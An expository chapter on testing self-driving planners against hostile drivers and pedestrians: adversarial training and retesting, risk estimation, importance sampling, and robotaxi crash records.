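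In large-scale self-play, copies of one policy drive all the vehicles, each toward its own destination. Developers don't have to design an attacker or record any traffic, and training exposes the policy to an enormous variety of situations, including many in which another car pushes in. But every copy also tries to avoid collisions, so the policy may do much worse against other kinds of driver, as the planners in the racing simulations did. Developers can vary the copies by making some drive more impatiently or take less care to avoid a crash. This prepares a planner for selfish drivers, but preparing it for hostile ones requires some copies that gain from a crash or from making another car stop.

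### Retesting with an adversary the planner has not met

A planner trained against one adversary should do well against that adversary, so the result says little about others. For a planner π and the adversary α₀ from its training,

E[U(π, α₀)] ≥ min over α of E[U(π, α)].

The score against the training adversary is thus an upper bound on the score against the worst one. Retraining can even raise the left side while lowering the right. Suppose a planner scores as follows in two kinds of attack (the numbers are illustrative):

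| | Car ahead brakes suddenly | Car behind follows too closely |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 80 |
| After training against the car ahead | 90 | 40 |

The planner has learned to brake early and hard. This has raised its score against the adversary it trained with from 60 to 90, but lowered its worst score from 60 to 40, because the driver behind can exploit hard braking.

The results above show some of this specialisation in the adversary. Nie and colleagues trained it against Plan-R1, which lost 4.2 points, while the five planners not used in the training lost 2.4 points on average. The attacks transfer, but they work best on the planner they were made for, so a new adversary made for the retrained planner would probably lower its score more than the old one does. The published test of the retrained planner used an adversary produced by the same method as the one it was trained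 against.

Zhao and Soatto make this objection to all training on adversaries prepared in advance, and prefer to generate hostile forecasts while the car is driving. The argument is sound, but their experiments don't test it because they left planners trained on prepared adversaries out of the comparison. Their own planner has a related limit, because its diffusion model keeps the hostile forecasts close to recorded traffic.

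A useful retest therefore needs a new search with an adversary that differs from the old one in more than its random seed. If the training adversary came from a learned traffic model, the test can use a direct search over accelerations within physical limits. If the training adversary attacked from the front, the test should include attackers behind and beside the ego vehicle. If training counted only collisions, the test should also reward the adversary for making the ego vehicle stop.

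The same applies to planners that use contingency branches or forecasts of hostile behavior, even though they have not been trained against an adversary. These planners rely on assumptions about when a driver reveals an intention, how long hostility lasts or how many vehicles take part, and the new adversary should be free to violate each assumption.

The retest also needs ordinary traffic and people such as the slow walker, because a planner can pass every hostile test by hesitating. The developers should not see the new adversary's attacks until the planner is final. Once they use those attacks to repair the planner again, the adversary has become part of the training, and the next retest needs a different one.

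## Estimating the risk that remains on real roads

A planner that survives every search will still meet people its testers did not imagine. An estimate of the harm they will do has three factors:

R = λ × p × h

Here λ is the number of hostile encounters per million miles, *p* the chance that an encounter ends in a collision, and *h* the chance that a collision seriously injures someone. Simulated adversaries can help estimate *p*, and impact speeds give a rough idea of *h*, but λ cannot be estimated by simulation. The ranges below are illustrative.

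| Quantity | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile encounters per million miles, λ | 0.01 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chance of a collision, *p* | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Chance of serious injury, *h* | 2% | 8% | 4 |
| Serious-injury collisions per million miles, R | 0.00001 | 0.16 | 16,000 |

The estimate of R ranges from one such collision in 100 billion miles to one in 6 million. Knowing λ exactly would narrow that range to sixteenfold, but it would still be a thousandfold if only *p* and *h* were known exactly. More simulation is still worthwhile because *p* is the factor that engineers can reduce most directly, but it won't make the estimate much more precise.

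### What clean miles prove

Counting accidents over many hours of driving is a poor way to measure R when accidents are rare, as a lemma by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues shows. Suppose a car has an accident with probability p₁ in each hour, independently of the other hours, with p₁ below 0.1. The chance of N hours without an accident is (1 − p₁)ᴺ. If N = 1/p₁, that chance is at least e⁻², or 13.5%. The bound is loose, and for small p₁ the true figure is about 37%. So a car that has a fatal accident once in a million hours on average has a better than one in three chance of having none in its first million hours, and its record would then look the same as that of a car that never has one.

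If events occur at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−rN). This probability is 5% when r ≈ 3/N, so zero events in N hours puts the rate below about 3/N with 95% confidence.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours and average 30 miles per hour, so a developer would have to drive at least 30 million miles to show that its cars match the human rate. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 90 million miles without a death, and showing a rate a thousand times lower takes 90 billion. They add that changing one line of the planning code restarts the count. That rule is too strict for a small fix to the parking software, but about right for a retrained planner, which may behave differently in any situation.

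The risk from hostile encounters is even harder to estimate, because most miles contain none. If λ is 0.1 per million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles without a hostile collision has had about ten hostile encounters. Ten encounters without a collision are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a *p* as high as 26%.

Simulated miles cost less than real ones, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator validated for one planner may be wrong for the next. For example, a new planner might occasionally do something odd enough to confuse human drivers. If the simulator doesn't model that confusion, it will miss the resulting crashes, even if it predicted the old planner's record well.

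### Importance sampling

Testers can also make simulated traffic dangerous on purpose and correct for it afterwards. Let P(x) be the probability of a scenario *x* in ordinary traffic and q(x) its probability in the test. The estimated crash probability is

(1/n) × Σ P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that end in a crash,

where *n* is the total number of runs. A crash counts for less if the test made its scenario more common than it is on the road.

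Suppose the merging car brakes very hard in one merge in 100,000, and the planner crashes in 20% of those merges and in no others. The true crash probability is then 2 in a million. A tester who simulates ordinary merges needs about 15 million runs to estimate it to within 30% with 90% confidence. If the merging car instead brakes hard in half of the runs, 1,000 runs give about 100 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002, the real rate of hard braking divided by the simulated rate. The estimate is 100 × 0.00002/1,000, again 2 in a million, and about 270 runs are enough for the same precision.

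The method becomes difficult when many vehicles act over many moments, because the weights multiply and the estimate can become very erratic. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) introduced an influential solution. Its simulated vehicles drive normally nearly all the time, and a trained policy decides when one of them should make a dangerous move, and with what probability. Training this policy is hard because a crash is impossible at most moments, so the policy learns nothing from most of the data. Feng and colleagues removed those moments and joined up the rest. In a demonstration where the policy's only task was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. The same algorithm learned the task from the remaining steps but failed with the full data.

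These are the numbers of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
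| Urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real car running Autoware drove on a physical track among virtual vehicles. The ordinary-traffic figures in those rows are calculated, because nobody drove 25 million laps for comparison. In the first setting, Feng and colleagues ran over 200 million ordinary simulations, and the two estimates agreed.

For hostile drivers, the difficulty is choosing P(x). Suppose people in the merging example start braking like that on purpose, after one merge in 1,000. The same simulated crashes now carry 100 times the weight, and the estimate rises to 200 in a million. The simulation measures only *p*, so the tester has to supply λ. A manoeuvre that never occurs in the recorded traffic gets a P(x) of zero, so the crashes it causes add nothing to the estimate. Feng and colleagues take P(x) from naturalistic driving, and their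 vehicles brake at no more than 4 m/s². Their method therefore efficiently estimates the risk in ordinary traffic, even though the test includes many dangerous manoeuvres.

Later work has extended the approach. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) applies dense reinforcement learning to test environments that adapt. Ji and colleagues (2025) use subset simulation, which splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If one merge in 100 leaves less than 10 m, one in 100 of those leaves less than 3 m, and one in 50 of those ends in a crash, the overall probability is again 2 in a million, but no step needs millions of runs. Ji and colleagues also learn their scenario distribution from real traffic, so they too need a separate source for the rate of hostile behaviour.

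### Once people learn the trick

The three factors multiplied to get R are not independent, because people respond to what works. In the game of chicken, for example, pedestrians step out more often when cars reliably yield. If a change to the planner halves *p* but triples λ, R rises by half, assuming the third factor stays the same. An encounter rate measured in a fleet's first months in a city doesn't reliably predict the later rate, because people don't yet know how the cars behave and may learn from videos that others post.

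Every car in a fleet may also have the same weakness, so a way to make one robotaxi brake may work on thousands of others within hours. A method that works on one human driver is less likely to work on other drivers.

This makes crash-free miles weaker evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a way of causing crashes becomes widely known, and that it then causes 200 collisions before the company fixes it. That averages ten collisions a year, yet the chance of five years without one is 77%. If the collisions happened independently at the same average rate, five such years would be practically impossible. Doubling the fleet doubles the miles but not the independent chances for someone to discover the method, so the 3/N rule gives far too low a bound on the collision rate.

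Shared software helps once the company knows about the problem, because one update can fix every car, as Zoox's did. The size of an outbreak depends on how fast the company notices and responds. With 20 attempts a day and a *p* of 5%, each day of delay leads to one collision on average. A safety argument that covers hostile behaviour should therefore include an estimate of how long detection and repair take.

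### What robotaxi crash records show

Waymo has by far the most useful public record. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, and compares crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
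| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo produced these figures, but others can check them because it publishes its mileage and takes the crashes from reports that US law requires. The injury benchmark includes an allowance for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to police. Without that allowance, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo is less careful in a September 2026 post, which turns an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes into "at least 841 people" spared. The estimate has a margin of error in both directions, so "at least" is too strong.

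The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar conclusion. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narrative of every reported crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Counting only crashes that met this test, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, with 76% fewer than human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

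In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Waymo (2024) also found that its cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles. The study uses liability claims as a stand-in for collisions where the insured vehicle was at fault, so it is poorly suited to finding cases where another road user exploited a car that was not at fault.

These totals include any hostile encounters that took place, so they provide some evidence about hostility. Waymo's serious-injury rate corresponds to about three crashes. Even if all of them had been deliberate, R would be below about 0.03 per million miles with 95% confidence, which rules out the top of the illustrative range. So far, nobody has exploited these cars often or harmfully enough to cancel out their advantage. But this bound applies only to past rates of hostility, and it doesn't rule out most of the range.

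The records are much less useful for telling which crashes were deliberate. Teoh and colleagues coded the type of crash, whether the automated car was the main contributor and whether the crash was serious enough to report, but not whether anyone intended it. Waymo's advantage is also smallest in the type of crash that exploitable braking would cause. Its rate of rear-ending others was 91% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of being rear-ended was only 40% lower. In Waymo's more recent data, front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of all injury crashes and are down only 48%, compared with 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections. One innocent explanation is that even a perfect driver can't do much about being hit from behind. The figures don't show how many of the drivers behind were responding to an unnecessary stop.

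In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) analyzed the mix of crash types across all US operators, a method that doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about 0.12 times as often as they were struck, while for human drivers the ratio was 1. Jang doubts that abrupt braking explains this, because automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when hit from behind. But a car that brakes abruptly can be hit before it stops, so this evidence doesn't rule out abrupt braking.

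Crash counts also miss some of the harms most relevant to adversarial road users. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its own car, since police databases don't count untouched vehicles either. That makes the comparison fair, but if a Waymo brakes for a feint and the two cars behind it collide with each other, the crash is missing from its rate. Teoh and colleagues code a crash as involving a pedestrian only if a vehicle touched one, so if a person makes the car brake and then walks off, a resulting rear-end collision isn't coded that way. Cases where people trap a robotaxi without causing a crash aren't counted at all.

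Researchers also cannot easily recover intent from the narratives, because the operators write them. Jang used a language model to code the narratives and found that its coding followed the operators' framing. The model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the contact areas showed that it was. Since June 2025, the federal order has also required fewer reports of minor incidents, and minor contacts might have been the earliest sign that people were testing the cars.

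Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most other operators because the US doesn't require them to report mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore warns against comparing raw crash counts, since a company that drives more will report more crashes.

The records do improve the estimate of *h*. Jang found that 52% of the driverless cars in reported crashes had no passengers. In the severity comparison, somebody was injured in 44% of the crashes where the automated car was occupied and 14% of those where it was empty. A fleet-wide average therefore understates the harm from attacks on occupied cars, which are the ones that somebody wanting to frighten or rob passengers would choose.

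### Comparison with an attentive driver

The human benchmarks above include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo also compares its system with a stricter standard, a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. It uses this model in research and in the collision-avoidance tests that help it decide whether software is ready for release. Waymo says it can't turn NIEON into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

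For hostile encounters, this kind of test is more useful than the fleet data. It compares how the two drivers handle a given conflict, so it concerns *p* directly and doesn't depend on how often the conflict occurs. What the result shows depends on which conflicts are chosen. If they come from ordinary crashes, the other road user made a mistake unrelated to Waymo's planner, and a good result shows that the planner can handle carelessness. To learn about exploitation, the tester has to let an adversary search for weaknesses in Waymo's software first, then test the NIEON driver in the same encounters.

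### What carmakers' testers do

For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one carmaker, who listed 12 unsolved problems in testing. The two rated highest were how to test end-to-end systems and how to argue that the testing is complete. The researchers then found 17 relevant studies and asked the practitioners what they thought of them. Sixteen of the studies generate dangerous scenarios, and only one deals with completeness.

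The practitioners already use subset simulation and similar sampling methods, but have trouble with them when a scenario has many variables. They liked a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle, because those situations show the differences between software versions most clearly. They thought an adversarial pedestrian trained by reinforcement learning would be useful, but they don't use one. Many of their scenarios are still recordings that they can't easily modify, which rules out most of the adaptive searches described earlier.

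Two of their preferences would leave hostile behaviour undertested. They favoured scenarios based on real traffic. Those are sensible for estimating ordinary risk, but they tend to exclude manoeuvres that nobody has tried yet. They also gave deadlocks between vehicles a lower priority than collisions. If a company takes the same view of stalls in general, it will be slow to find the ways people can trap its cars. These preferences come from one company, and robotaxi operators, whose cars have no driver to take over, may well have different ones.

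### What the rules ask

Regulators mostly frame this risk in terms of what is foreseeable, as UN Regulation 157 does. The EU's Regulation 2022/1426 requires fully automated vehicles to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios in the conditions they are built for. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. UL 4600, a US standard, expects developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy, but it sets no numerical pass mark. US federal crash reporting instead collects evidence after a crash.

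These standards fit careless drivers much better than hostile ones. The IEEE definition of foreseeable behaviour requires a "credible or measurable" rate of occurrence, but a new way of exploiting a planner has no measurable rate until people start using it. A developer could then argue that the first resulting crash was unforeseeable, even if its own adversarial search had found the same manoeuvre months before.

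"Credible" allows a better reading, in which a manoeuvre is foreseeable once a search has found it and a person of ordinary skill could carry it out. The company would then list the manoeuvre in its safety case with its estimated *p* and *h*, give the encounter rate as an assumption, and state how many real attempts would require it to restrict the service or change the planner.
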